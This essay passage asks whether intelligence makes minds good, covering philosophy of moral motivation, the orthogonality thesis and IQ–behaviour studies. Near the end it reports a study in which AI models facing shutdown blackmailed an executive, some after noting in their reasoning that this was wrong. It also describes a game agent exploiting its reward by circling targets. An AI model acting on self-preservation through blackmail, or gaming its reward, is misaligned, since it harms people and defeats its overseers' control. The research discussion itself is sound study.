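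The Akan of Ghana provide a closer parallel to Aristotle. Their word for wisdom, *nyansa*, covers both solving practical problems and reflecting on the principles behind human life. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye, quoted by Oppong, says that someone who cleverly deceives people would not, and should not, count as wise, however smart he is. "Should not" suggests that Gyekye is partly recommending this usage, and he relied on proverbs and customs, not a survey. Akan storytellers also enjoy the trickster Ananse, a spider who tries to hoard all the world's wisdom in a pot but fails when his son points out a better way to carry it up a tree.

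In Kenya, the philosopher Henry Odera Oruka looked for people whom their communities regarded as sages. He used the Luo word *japaro*, "thinker", from the same root as *paro*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *African Sage Philosophy*, he thought a sage's worth lay in how they lived as well as in their ideas. This high standard applies to a few respected advisers, not to everyone who is clever.

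### What these studies can't show

The greatest difficulty is choosing the word to ask about. Oppong notes that African languages have no exact equivalent of "intelligence", so researchers have to look for the nearest word. Suppose a Chewa psychologist came to London and decided that "good sense" was the nearest English phrase to *nzelu*. If she asked people which of their neighbours had good sense, they would probably name those who are reliable and don't start fights. She might conclude that the English think intelligence includes reliability, even though she hadn't asked about intelligence.

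Even the parts of a word's meaning are hard to translate. WGBH translates *chenjela* as "cleverness", while Oppong's summary of the same research translates it as "expertise", which would give a reader quite a different idea of it. Oppong also describes a study of Ewe speakers in Togo, who tended to talk about intelligence with verbs and expressions about parts of the body, so asking for "the Ewe word for intelligence" would have missed most of what they said.

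Many of the questions were about children. Adults want children to run errands and do as they are told, so their praise of obedience is unsurprising. *Is non conformity weird* points out that ideas of intelligence in many cultures emphasise obedience and social responsibility. But obedience isn't the same as virtue. A boy who helps his uncle sell stolen bicycles because he was told to is obedient and responsible, but he is also helping a thief. Asking about adults, including clever ones who behave badly, would better show whether people link intelligence with goodness.

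The communities were also small and changing. In Uganda in the 1970s, Mallory Wober found that villagers thought of intelligence as slow, while teachers in town thought of it as fast. Serpell found that most of the Chewa pupils who failed to get into secondary school blamed their own lack of *nzelu*, so they were already using the word for what school examinations measure. Oppong screened 4,704 articles alone, and his conclusion about an African idea of intelligence rests on the three studies that qualified. Three communities are too few to represent a continent with well over a thousand languages.

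The contrast with the West may also be smaller than it looks. Around 1980, Sternberg and his colleagues asked Americans at a railway station, a supermarket and a college library about intelligence. The qualities that emerged included admitting mistakes, having a social conscience and being honest with oneself and others. Americans don't seem to limit intelligence to what IQ tests measure either, at least when asked to describe it freely.

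### How common the distinction is

| Source | Admired quality | Does it include goodness? | Word for suspect cleverness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mencius* | *zhi* | Yes | The same word |
| *Daodejing* | *ming* | Roughly | *zhi*, *qiao* |
| Hebrew Bible | *hokhmah* | Usually | The same word, or *ormah* |
| Matthew 10:16 | *phronimos* | No, so innocence is added | None |
| *al-Kafi* | *'aql* | Yes | *nakra*, *shaytana* |
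| Akan (Gyekye) | *nyansa* | Yes | None given |
| Chewa | *nzelu* | It includes responsibility | *chenjela*, in some uses |
| Luo | *rieko* | Not by itself | None reported |
| Baoulé | *n'glouèlê* | It includes helpfulness | None reported |
| Taiwan | intelligence | It includes social skill | None reported |

The idea that the best kind of thinking involves goodness is therefore common. It appears in seven of the ten rows, if we count the Chewa and the Baoulé, whose words include responsibility or helpfulness but perhaps not the whole of virtue. Suspicion of cleverness is also common, and most of the older texts contain both ideas. Only *al-Kafi* clearly has a fixed pair of words, one for good wisdom and one for its bad imitation. Elsewhere people used one word for both and relied on context, as English speakers do when they call both a surgeon and a pickpocket "skilful".

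The blanks in the last column are weak evidence, because the field researchers mostly asked which qualities people admire. They may well have missed a Baoulé word for a sly child, for example, because they didn't ask for one.

These ten cases are not a random sample of the world's cultures, and some are related. Matthew knew the Hebrew scriptures, and many Chewa people are Christians. But the Chinese texts are independent of the Bible and of Aristotle, so the West invented neither the link nor the suspicion. The European argument about which idea is recent mainly concerns the modern habit of measuring intelligence and ranking people by the result. None of the older texts suggests, as Terman did in 1916, that a person who is slow at arithmetic is likely to be wicked.

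## Whether understanding what is right moves a mind to do it

Many views that tie wisdom to goodness assume that people who understand what is right will want to do it. If so, and if intelligent people understand more, intelligence should make people better. But suppose the clever, dishonest accountant agrees that hiding the loss is wrong. She can explain why more clearly than her honest colleague can, and she hides it anyway, without struggle or regret. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is possible.

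### Whether moral judgements motivate

Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be at least slightly motivated to do it. On this view, the motivation is part of what makes the judgement a moral one. Externalists think a moral judgement motivates people only when they also have a suitable desire, such as a desire to be a good person.

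Plato seems to have held a much stronger form of internalism. J. L. Mackie, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, read him as saying that knowledge of the Good would overrule every contrary inclination, so philosophers could safely have unchecked power. Hardly any philosophers believe this now. Modern internalists allow that a stronger desire can outweigh the motivation to do what is right, and that depression or weakness of will can cancel it. So even if they are right, an intelligent person might see what she ought to do, feel slightly motivated to do it, and do something else.

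Michael Smith defends internalism by pointing out that people's motives change when their moral opinions do. If a friend persuades a woman who protests outside abortion clinics that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting. An internalist can explain this easily, but Smith thinks an externalist has to say that she always wanted to do the right thing, whatever it turned out to be. He thinks that is the wrong motive for a good person to have, and calls it a "fetish". A man who visits his sick father only because visiting sick fathers is right seems to care more about morality than about his father.

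Externalists reply that a person can have both motives. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir suggests that someone may first help out of a desire to be moral and then come to care about helping for its own sake. A volunteer might start visiting a lonely neighbour out of duty and later look forward to the visits. David Brink adds that if sympathy is common enough among human beings, moral judgements will motivate people reliably, though not by necessity. These replies seem to show that the ordinary link between judgement and motive doesn't settle the dispute. But if Brink is right, the link depends on human sympathy, and a very different kind of mind might not have any.

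Some philosophers, including John McDowell and Margaret Little, reject Hume's claim that belief can't move someone to act without a desire. They think a virtuous person sees a situation so fully, as part of an understanding of how to live, that seeing it this way is enough to move her. On their view, somebody who isn't moved has failed to understand something. This is close to what Socrates and Aristotle thought.

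### The amoralist

The accountant who knows that fraud is wrong and doesn't care is an amoralist. Externalists say she must be possible, since we can imagine her. Most internalists say we have misdescribed her. R. M. Hare thought such people use moral words in "inverted commas", as when a criminal who wants a shorter sentence tells the judge that what he did was wrong, meaning only that other people call it wrong. Other internalists say she doesn't fully grasp moral words, as someone blind from birth might use the word "red" correctly without quite knowing what red is.

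Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists also appeal to everyday examples, including people with depression. Many internalists have responded that moral judgements motivate only people who are rational, or psychologically normal. But a woman who has worked for twenty years to help the sick and poor might decide that she has done enough and lose any urge to continue, while still thinking that she ought to. She needn't be depressed, or have changed what she means by "ought". Some internalists can accept this case because they require only that some related judgements come with motivation, which might be her own earlier ones. Others say that her belief counts as moral if beliefs of that kind motivate the people around her. That concedes a lot, because someone could then hold moral beliefs all her life without being motivated by them, provided that her neighbours were motivated by theirs.

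Adina Roskies thinks internalism is true but trivial if it says only that moral judgements motivate everyone who is practically rational, and defines such people as those who want to do what they judge best. She thinks any stronger version is false.

Much of this dispute is about whether the accountant's opinion should be called a "moral judgement". Both sides can agree that she talks fluently about ethics and correctly predicts what honest people will condemn, but still steals. Knowing which side is right would not help a bank decide whether to trust her. In the terms of this debate, she has moral competence without moral motivation, and an internalist who denies this has to use "competence" in a more demanding sense.

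### What psychopathy might show

Psychopathic people feel little guilt or empathy and often treat others callously, so they look like real amoralists, people who are indifferent to morality. Many philosophers have argued that psychopaths reason perfectly well and lack only the right feelings, so morality must come from feeling rather than reason. Zarpentine uses research on psychopaths to make this argument against Smith, who thinks that moral requirements are requirements of reason. If a perfectly rational person can be indifferent to morality, then reason doesn't require anyone to care about it.

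Maibom (2005) argues in *Moral unreason* that psychopaths' practical reasoning is impaired, and that philosophers who base morality on reason can therefore explain psychopaths' behaviour as well as those who base it on feeling. For example, a man who robs a shop on impulse a week before his parole ends has wronged the shopkeeper, but he has also harmed his own interests.

Researchers also disagree about whether psychopaths make moral judgements at all. Even young children think that if the teacher allowed it, talking in class would be fine but hitting somebody would still be wrong. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopathic patients in British secure hospitals didn't draw this distinction, and said that breaking ordinary rules would be wrong even if nobody had made them. This suggests that they don't understand what is special about morality, in which case they aren't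 amoralists in the philosopher's sense. But patients who hope for release have a reason to condemn everything. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues avoided this problem in 2012 by telling prisoners how many of the acts on a list most people would consider wrong regardless of the rules, so that nobody could do well by condemning them all. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores did about as well as the others. A 2013 review by Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong also concluded that psychopaths may have fairly normal powers of moral judgement.

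An internalist can still say that a psychopath may sort acts correctly without judging them wrong, just as a tourist can learn which foods a religion forbids without thinking it wrong to eat them. Psychopathy also comes in degrees, and people with the same diagnosis can differ in how much empathy they lack, so psychopathy is a poor test of a theory about what every possible moral judge must be like.

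Roskies has a better example: people with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These patients score normally on tests of intelligence and reasoning, and they say the same things about moral problems as other people do. But they don't reliably act on what they say, a condition doctors call "acquired sociopathy". Their skin also doesn't show the usual response to emotionally charged pictures, which Roskies takes as evidence that they feel no motivation. Patients injured as adults had already learned what "wrong" means, so it is harder to claim that they never understood it.

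Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine reply that these patients may be motivated when they make moral judgements, or may be using moral words only in Hare's sense. The skin measurements are weak evidence either way, since a calm person can keep a promise. But whether or not the patients make real moral judgements, they kept their intelligence while their behaviour got worse, so reasoning well about moral problems evidently isn't enough to make a person act well.

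### Gewirth's argument from freedom

Someone might still hope to convince an amoralist that she has made a mistake in reasoning, by starting from something she already accepts. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to do this in *Reason and Morality* (1978). His argument goes roughly as follows, with each step said from the agent's own point of view:

1. I act for some purpose, which I regard as good enough to pursue.
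2. I couldn't achieve this purpose, or almost any other, without freedom and some basic well-being, such as life and health.
3. So I must regard my own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must hold that other people ought not to take them from me, which means claiming a right to them.
5. My reason for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
6. Other people are also agents with purposes, so to be consistent I must accept that they have the same right.
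7. Therefore I ought to respect other people's freedom and well-being as well as my own.

Gewirth called this conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. Suppose a kidnapper has locked a woman in a cellar. He needs his freedom to collect the ransom, so he thinks the police ought not to lock him up. If he thinks this because he has purposes that prison would frustrate, he has to admit that the woman has purposes too, and that he ought not to lock her up either. If Gewirth is right, every wrongdoer contradicts himself, and a sufficiently intelligent one should be able to notice. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), a paper on what artificial agents could want, Armstrong mentions that András Kornai has used the argument as a starting point for thinking about the morality of AI.

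The standard objection is to the fourth step. Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* that claiming a right to something is quite different from saying that I need it. The kidnapper can say he needs his freedom and will fight anyone who tries to take it, without saying the police would be wrong to try. He can also admit that his victim needs her freedom just as much. Similarly, each player in a chess game has to protect her own king, but neither thinks her opponent ought to leave it alone.

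Gewirth answers that the "ought" in the fourth step is not yet a moral one. It expresses only what the kidnapper must demand, given his own needs. If he said that other people may take his freedom, he would be accepting the loss of something he has just called necessary. But if we apply this weaker "ought" to everyone, it follows only that each person has reason to demand his own freedom. The kidnapper can agree with that and still keep his captive locked in the cellar. So the claim in the fourth step is either too weak to give him any duties or already contains the moral idea that Gewirth was trying to establish. Gewirth still has defenders, notably Deryck Beyleveld, but this objection seems to succeed.

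Even a sound version of the argument would have a limited effect on someone who didn't mind being inconsistent. The kidnapper might follow every step, admit that he is contradicting himself, and decide that he would rather have the money.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This claim, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, extends the independence view from human beings to every possible mind. His basic reason is that planning can serve any goal. But he notes that a very unintelligent system might not have room for complicated goals, and that a mind that could change itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

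Armstrong goes further and writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient. He also excludes goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, for instance because it would need twenty years to check what it wanted. His narrower thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any other goal.

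He argues that if this were false, there would have to be some goal, perhaps making paperclips, that no intelligent agent could have. A society that spent a million years and enormous resources trying to build an agent with that goal would be bound to fail, however well it understood AI. He also imagines an "oracle", a machine that only answers questions accurately. A simpler machine designed to make paperclips could use the oracle to find which of its options would produce the most. Together they would form a highly intelligent system with the goal of making paperclips. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to explain why accurate predictions would stop working when used for a worthless purpose. These arguments are hard to reject as arguments about what is possible.

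Whether intelligence leads a mind to do what is right depends on what we mean by intelligence. Müller and Cannon think that people who warn about AI often use the word in two senses. These people mean general intelligence when they say that machines may surpass us, but only skill at achieving goals when they say that a machine could have any goal. People have general intelligence, and they can ask whether their aims are worth having. A machine that surpassed us in every way should be able to ask this too, and might realise that paperclips aren't worth much.

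Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), replies that being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give anyone a motive to change it. If the machine gave up its goal of making paperclips, there would be fewer paperclips, which is the only outcome it has a motive to avoid. Similarly, a father might understand that a pill would make him happy and indifferent to his daughter, and refuse it because he loves her. This answers Müller and Cannon if the machine has a single fixed goal that governs everything it does. People sometimes revise what they care about most, but Dung suggests that the machine's goal might be more like our drive to eat or breathe, which we don't revise. The comparison isn't perfect, because hunger strikers refuse food for a cause, although they presumably still feel hungry.

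### Three versions of the thesis

People often mean different things by the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom and Armstrong defend the claim that highly intelligent minds with bad or pointless goals are possible. A second claim is that such minds are easy to make. A third is that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in practice, so learning how intelligent a mind is would tell us nothing about what it wants.

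The first claim doesn't imply the other two. It is possible to write a long novel without the letter "e", and a few people have done it, but you can be confident that a novel taken off the shelf contains plenty. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay from an online forum, argues that people slide from one claim to another, partly because "orthogonal" suggests "uncorrelated". Its author asked readers what the thesis implies, and 14 out of 16 said that there is little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a poll with different wording, 10 out of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that people do confuse the claims.

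Bostrom qualifies the second claim by saying that even if we knew how to build the intelligent part of a machine, it might not be easy to give it a particular goal. He also thinks a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to give it than human values. So how easy it is to make a mind with bad goals depends on the goals and on how people build it.

The third claim is the most doubtful. Most people who build AI don't want it to destroy the world, so most of the intelligent machines that exist could be harmless even if dangerous ones are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* also suggests that a mind might have to develop some real sense of social responsibility to model other people's social behaviour well. Dung discusses a similar idea from the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that people learn to notice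 what matters morally together with what matters in other ways, so that each ability depends on the other. If this is also true of machines, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems.

Dung objects that being sensitive to moral considerations is different from being moved by them. This is a fair reply if Railton means only that intelligent machines will notice when people are suffering, since a confidence trickster also notices suffering and exploits it. But if learning to notice suffering usually involves coming to care about it, intelligence and good goals could be strongly correlated, and the first version of the thesis would still be true.

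Armstrong begins his paper with scientists of very different character: Darwin was humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and Shirō Ishii ran Japan's biological warfare programme during the Second World War. These examples show that brilliant people can have very different values, but not that brilliance and values are uncorrelated.

### Why moral realism is not enough

Moral realists think that there are moral facts, which don't depend on what anyone believes about them. Even if a sufficiently intelligent mind discovered these facts, it might still not behave well. Discovering a fact doesn't always give someone a reason to act on it, just as an astronomer can know how far away a star is without wanting to go there.

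The mathematician Olle Häggström described how internalism could fill this gap. If there are moral facts, minds can know them, and sincere moral judgements always motivate, then a superintelligent mind would seem bound to have some motivation to do what is right. Many philosophers accept at least one of these premises. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, about 41 per cent towards internalism and 45 per cent towards externalism. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so probably fewer people hold both realism and internalism than these figures might suggest.

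Dung argues that the inference fails even if all three premises are true. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it doesn't predict how a mind will change as it becomes very intelligent. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips. An internalist will say that the machine never sincerely judged that killing is wrong, just as internalists say of the amoralist. That may be the right way to describe the machine, but it doesn't make the machine any less dangerous.

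Bostrom says that a mind might plan superbly while lacking whatever further ability it needs to understand moral facts fully. A defender of Häggström's argument could reply that such a machine isn't really superintelligent, because it lacks genuine knowledge of morality, but it would be just as dangerous whether or not we called it intelligent. Bostrom also points out that a mind could be moved by moral beliefs and still pursue another goal, if it wanted that goal strongly enough. So internalism would guarantee good behaviour only if combined with Plato's idea that knowledge of the good overrules everything else.

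Dung thinks that refuting the orthogonality thesis requires showing that a mind needs particular goals to learn particular skills. The usual way of training machines by trial and error suggests that it doesn't, at least for simple skills. Programmers choose how to award points, and the machine learns to collect them. In a boat-racing game, for example, a program learned to go round in circles hitting the same targets because this scored better than finishing the race. Dung admits that nobody knows whether a machine could learn the whole range of human abilities no matter what it was rewarded for.

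### Aaronson and Yudkowsky

In his March 2023 blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts the first version of the orthogonality thesis but rejects what he calls the "practically-relevant version". Since orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, he jokes that he believes at most in the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He agrees that a superintelligence could care about nothing but paperclips, just as there are people with an IQ of 180 who care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals so completely.

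His main argument is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, by widening their sympathies and helping to bring about the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. If you accept the practical version of the thesis, he says, you can't regard knowledge as a means of moral improvement. You would have to say that it is good for people who already share your values and bad for everyone else.

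He also calls the Second World War an enormous test of the thesis. He says most of the professors who supported Hitler were second-rate and resented better colleagues, such as Max Planck and David Hilbert, who despised Nazism. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as exceptions. The Allies had most of the great scientists, and he thinks this was partly because they were the more moral side.

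The Second World War is a poor test of whether intelligence and virtue are linked. The Nazis drove Jewish scientists out of their jobs and then the country, so many of those who worked for the Allies had not been free to choose a side. One reader pointed out in the comments that the Red Army, which did most of the fighting against Germany, served another totalitarian government. Another mentioned Fritz Haber, a brilliant German chemist who turned chlorine into a weapon in the First World War. Aaronson answered that the good side had better scientists, but this doesn't show that their intelligence made them good.

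Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could kill everyone, replied in the comments on Aaronson's post that all this evidence comes from human beings, who have many of the same emotions and desires, reflect on themselves in similar ways and, in recent times, share much of their culture. Becoming more intelligent might change an alien mind's motives too, he said, but not necessarily in the same direction. A paperclip maximiser could reflect on itself and still not become friendly, because there are "multiple fixpoints of reflection". This means that more than one set of values can survive careful thought, so a machine that starts out caring about paperclips may examine its values and keep them, just as a person who starts out caring about people may.

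Aaronson answered that he had never denied that such minds were possible. His claim was about the minds people are likely to design, which he expected to be more like GPT, learning about the world and about what they ought to do in it at the same time. He wasn't sure whether this meant he rejected the thesis or whether his view needed a new name. He defended his use of evidence from humans by asking where else he could get evidence while only sitting and thinking, and said he was far more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about how much anyone could learn about future AI that way. When another reader asked why he should be confident that the human evidence would carry over to machines, he said he was far from confident. He said his "uncertain analogies" only made disaster seem less likely, to the point where he couldn't say whether AI was more likely to destroy the world or to save it.

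Yudkowsky's objection is strong. Education may improve people because they already care about others, so when they learn how slaves live, they want to help. The same facts would have no such effect on a mind that didn't care. So Aaronson was wrong to think that we must choose between the thesis and the value of education. Another reader said that education might be good for beings with human brains, but that we can't conclude anything from that about minds in general. Aaronson is right, however, that people don't pick AI systems at random from all possible minds. They train them on human writing, which is full of human concerns.

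Experiments on AI models now provide some evidence, though it is hard to interpret because companies train most of their models to behave well. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. More capable models had more consistent preferences, and their preferences were also more alike, which counts against the idea that ability and goals are unrelated in practice. But the models weren't converging on good values, and GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that the value of a person's life depended on their nationality. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic let 16 models handle email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several companies often tried to blackmail him, and some wrote in their reasoning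 that this was unethical before doing it. The situation was artificial and the results may not hold for later models, but they show that a model can identify an act as wrong and do it anyway, even after its makers have tried to train it to behave well.

In the same discussion, Aaronson said that, in his experience, kindliness has no correlation with education or intelligence. But he thinks that making morally justified decisions in unfamiliar situations clearly is correlated with both, although neither is necessary or sufficient for it. For example, a hospital porter and a professor of medicine may be equally likely to comfort a frightened patient, but the professor may be better at deciding who should get the last ventilator in an epidemic. The second claim seems plausible, since people can rely less on habit in unfamiliar situations. But Aaronson was generalising from people he had met,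 and a computer scientist probably spends most of his time with highly intelligent people. Height predicts skill much less well among basketball professionals than in the whole population, because nearly all professionals are tall. Similarly, kindliness and intelligence could be correlated in the whole population without his noticing.

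## Whether more intelligent people behave better

Aaronson based his judgment on the people he happened to know. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared intelligence scores with court records, experimental results and questionnaire answers covering far more people. This evidence can show whether more intelligent people behave better on average, though it doesn't measure virtue directly.

### What a small correlation means

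A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two things go together. Most of the correlations in this field are smaller than 0.2. Suppose everybody had a score for intelligence and another for goodness, and both scores followed the normal bell curve. If we picked two people at random and there were no correlation, the more intelligent one would also be the better one half the time. With a correlation of 0.1, this would happen about 53 per cent of the time, and with 0.2, about 56 per cent. (The chance is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation.)

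When a behaviour is rare, a small correlation with intelligence can look much larger if it is expressed as a ratio between groups. Suppose 2 per cent of a high-scoring group have a serious criminal conviction, compared with 7.2 per cent of an equally large low-scoring group. The low scorers are 3.6 times as likely to have one, but almost 93 per cent of them do not, and the correlation between group and conviction is only about 0.12.

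### Crime

Goddard and Terman claimed on poor evidence that people with low intelligence scores tend to be criminals. Later researchers with much better data have also found a link, though a far weaker one than Terman imagined. Schwartz, Savolainen, Aaltonen and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, compared the verbal, mathematical and spatial reasoning scores of Finnish men born in 1987 with nine measures of offending from official records. The psychologist James Thompson (2015), in *Dull minds and criminal acts*, reports that the study covered 21,513 men and quotes its main finding, that men in the lowest three of nine ability bands were 3.6 times as likely as men in the top three to have a felony conviction by the age of 21.

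Crime fell fairly steadily as intelligence rose, with small exceptions at both ends. The least intelligent men offended slightly less than those just above them, perhaps because carers supervise some of them. Offending also rose a little among the most intelligent. One of Thompson's readers objected that the army tests conscripts during basic training, so the sample leaves out men who chose civilian service or dropped out in the first two weeks.

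The encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Crime* describes an older Danish study of 4,552 men, which found a correlation of −0.19 between IQ and criminal offences. That is close in size to the 0.2 in the babysitter example.

The most informative study, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström's *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by…?* (2012), linked the army test scores of 700,514 Swedish men to all their convictions for violent crime up to 2009. On a nine-point scale, the brothers in the study with no violent conviction averaged 5.2 and those with one averaged 3.8, a difference of about ten IQ points.

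### Income, family and getting caught

Poverty might explain the link, if growing up poor both lowers test scores and leads people into crime. But when Frisell and colleagues adjusted for family income, living with a single mother and the size of the town, the regression coefficient for the link hardly changed, going from −0.19 to −0.18. Other research suggests that income matters less than many people think. According to *Assessing Patterns of Anti-Social and Risky Behaviour in the Millennium Cohort Study*, the first meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of social class and crime found an average effect of only −0.09. *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders* compared siblings in a study of more than 650,000 Finns and found no sign that low family income in childhood caused arrests for violence.

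But families differ in ways besides income. Some parents are violent, for example, and some live in neighbourhoods with more gangs. Frisell and colleagues therefore compared brothers who grew up together. The coefficient weakened to −0.10, but the less able brother was still more likely to commit a violent crime, so the home they shared did not explain the whole link.

Measurement error accounts for part of that fall. Luck affects everyone's test scores, and because brothers tend to have similar abilities, it explains a larger share of the difference between their scores than of the difference between strangers' scores. Frisell and colleagues calculated that with a reasonably reliable test, luck alone would have weakened the coefficient to between −0.14 and −0.17. So roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the link remains after we allow for what full brothers share.

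Even this remainder may not be an effect of intelligence. Brothers differ in some of their genes and experiences, and a boy who struggles to pay attention might do badly on the test and also lose his temper more often. Another Swedish study, of over a million men, found that the sons of men with criminal records tend to have lower cognitive ability. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Sons’ Intelligence Linked to Fathers’ Criminal History*, the researchers attributed this to genes that father and son share, not to anything the fathers did. Some of the same genes may therefore affect both test scores and crime.

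Court records also miss criminals who aren't caught. *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* (Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz, 2018) found that among young Americans who broke the law, those with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to avoid arrest. But *IQ and delinquency* (Moffitt and Silva, 1988) found that among 13-year-olds who had broken the law, those known to the police had about the same average IQ as those who weren't. Both groups scored lower than children who hadn't broken the law.

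Surveys that ask people what they have done don't depend on who gets arrested. For *Explaining the relation between IQ and delinquency*, Donald Lynam and colleagues asked 430 boys in Pittsburgh about stealing cars, breaking into buildings and selling drugs. Those who admitted serious offences scored about eight to ten IQ points lower than the others. The link remained after the researchers accounted for race, class and how hard the boys tried on the test. Differences in who gets caught therefore seem to exaggerate the link without creating it.

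### Very intelligent offenders

In *Criminal Genius* (2016), the criminologist James Oleson compared the crimes reported by 465 people with an average IQ of about 149 and 756 others whose average was about 115. His postal questionnaire covered 72 offences, from abusing privileges at work to homicide. The high-IQ group reported more offences, and more of them reported at least one. The share of people admitting to at least one white-collar crime, such as forging a signature or misreporting income on a tax form, rose by about three percentage points for every ten points of IQ.

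*Criminal Genius* does not make a strong case that crime is more common at both ends of the intelligence scale, although Marvelli (2017) concludes in a review that it does. Oleson recruited his high-IQ group from a society for people with very high scores, elite universities and prisons, but his comparison group included no prisoners. The two groups also filled in the questionnaire seven years apart. The comparison group was itself well above average in intelligence, so the results provide no evidence about people of ordinary or low intelligence.

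Oleson's questionnaire is more useful as a reminder that the courts see some kinds of dishonesty much more often than others. A man who snatches a handbag has a fair chance of ending up in the crime statistics, while an accountant who hides a loss in a subsidiary or inflates her expenses for twenty years probably doesn't. Studies of convictions may therefore show that intelligent people rob and assault others less often without showing that they are more honest.

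### Honesty when nobody can check

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested more than 10,000 American schoolchildren by giving them chances to lie, cheat and steal. The more intelligent children were more honest. But many of the chances to cheat came in school tests, where children who already knew the answers had little reason to copy them.

Bradley Ruffle and Yossef Tobol avoided this problem in *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth* (2017). They asked 427 Israeli soldiers to roll a die in private and report the number, and gave them half an hour's early leave for each point. Nobody could know whether a particular soldier had lied, but an honest group should average about 3.5. Soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance assessment reported lower numbers on average, which suggests they lied less. The same pattern appeared among 156 civilians who rolled for cash.

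Being intelligent didn't help the soldiers cheat in this experiment, since anyone can say "six". But an intelligent accountant can hide a loss more safely than a less intelligent one. The experiment therefore didn't test whether intelligent people stay honest when their ability brings them temptations that other people don't have.

### Cooperation

Intelligent people also seem to cooperate better, at least when they deal with the same person repeatedly. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) had students play the prisoner's dilemma for money. In each round, each player chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, they got 48 points each, and if both defected, they got 25 each. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance that the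 same pair would play another.

A player who defects against a cooperative partner gains two points. But if the partner then defects for the rest of the game, the player earns 23 fewer points in each later round. On average there are three more rounds, so the total loss is about 69 points.

The researchers had given the students a reasoning test and put high and low scorers in separate groups, without telling them why. At first, the two groups cooperated about equally often. By the end, the high scorers were cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the low scorers about 40 per cent.

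Kindness doesn't seem to explain why the high scorers cooperated more. When the researchers asked whether people had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, the two groups gave similar answers. If kindness had made the difference, the high scorers should also have cooperated more when the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, but apart from one unusual session, they didn't. And when a partner defected, they were at least as ready as the others to defect in return.

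The low scorers' main mistake was defecting right after a round in which both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which someone can state a rule but fails to apply it. In games where betraying a partner brought no immediate gain, the two groups came to cooperate equally well. So the high scorers were better at keeping a long-term benefit in mind when tempted by a small immediate gain. They resemble Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because he sees that it is good for business.

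The same experiment measured agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust. Agreeable students cooperated more at first, but the effect wore off. This suggests that good will may not be enough to sustain cooperation, although a laboratory game with strangers is not much like a friendship.

Intelligence can also hinder cooperation. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were. In the prisoner's dilemma, more intelligent players then had less trust in less able partners, and cooperation fell. In another game, where the players had to agree on one of two outcomes, the more intelligent ones tried to force the outcome they preferred.

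Surveys show that more intelligent people are more likely to say they trust others. According to PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting but early hardship cuts this benefit in half*, this link is only about half as strong among people who grew up with disadvantages. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* suggests that people in harsh surroundings have fewer chances to learn that trusting others is beneficial. If so, an intelligent child in a dangerous neighbourhood may correctly conclude that it is better to be suspicious.

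### Character

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike expected virtues to go with ability, as *Relationships between Personality and Cognitive Ability* notes. Psychologists have since compared intelligence with the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Openness and neuroticism have the clearest links with intelligence. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* cites correlations of 0.25 to 0.33 for openness and −0.10 to −0.15 for neuroticism. *Personality and intelligence* (Anglim and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis covering 162,636 people, found somewhat weaker correlations of 0.20 and −0.09.

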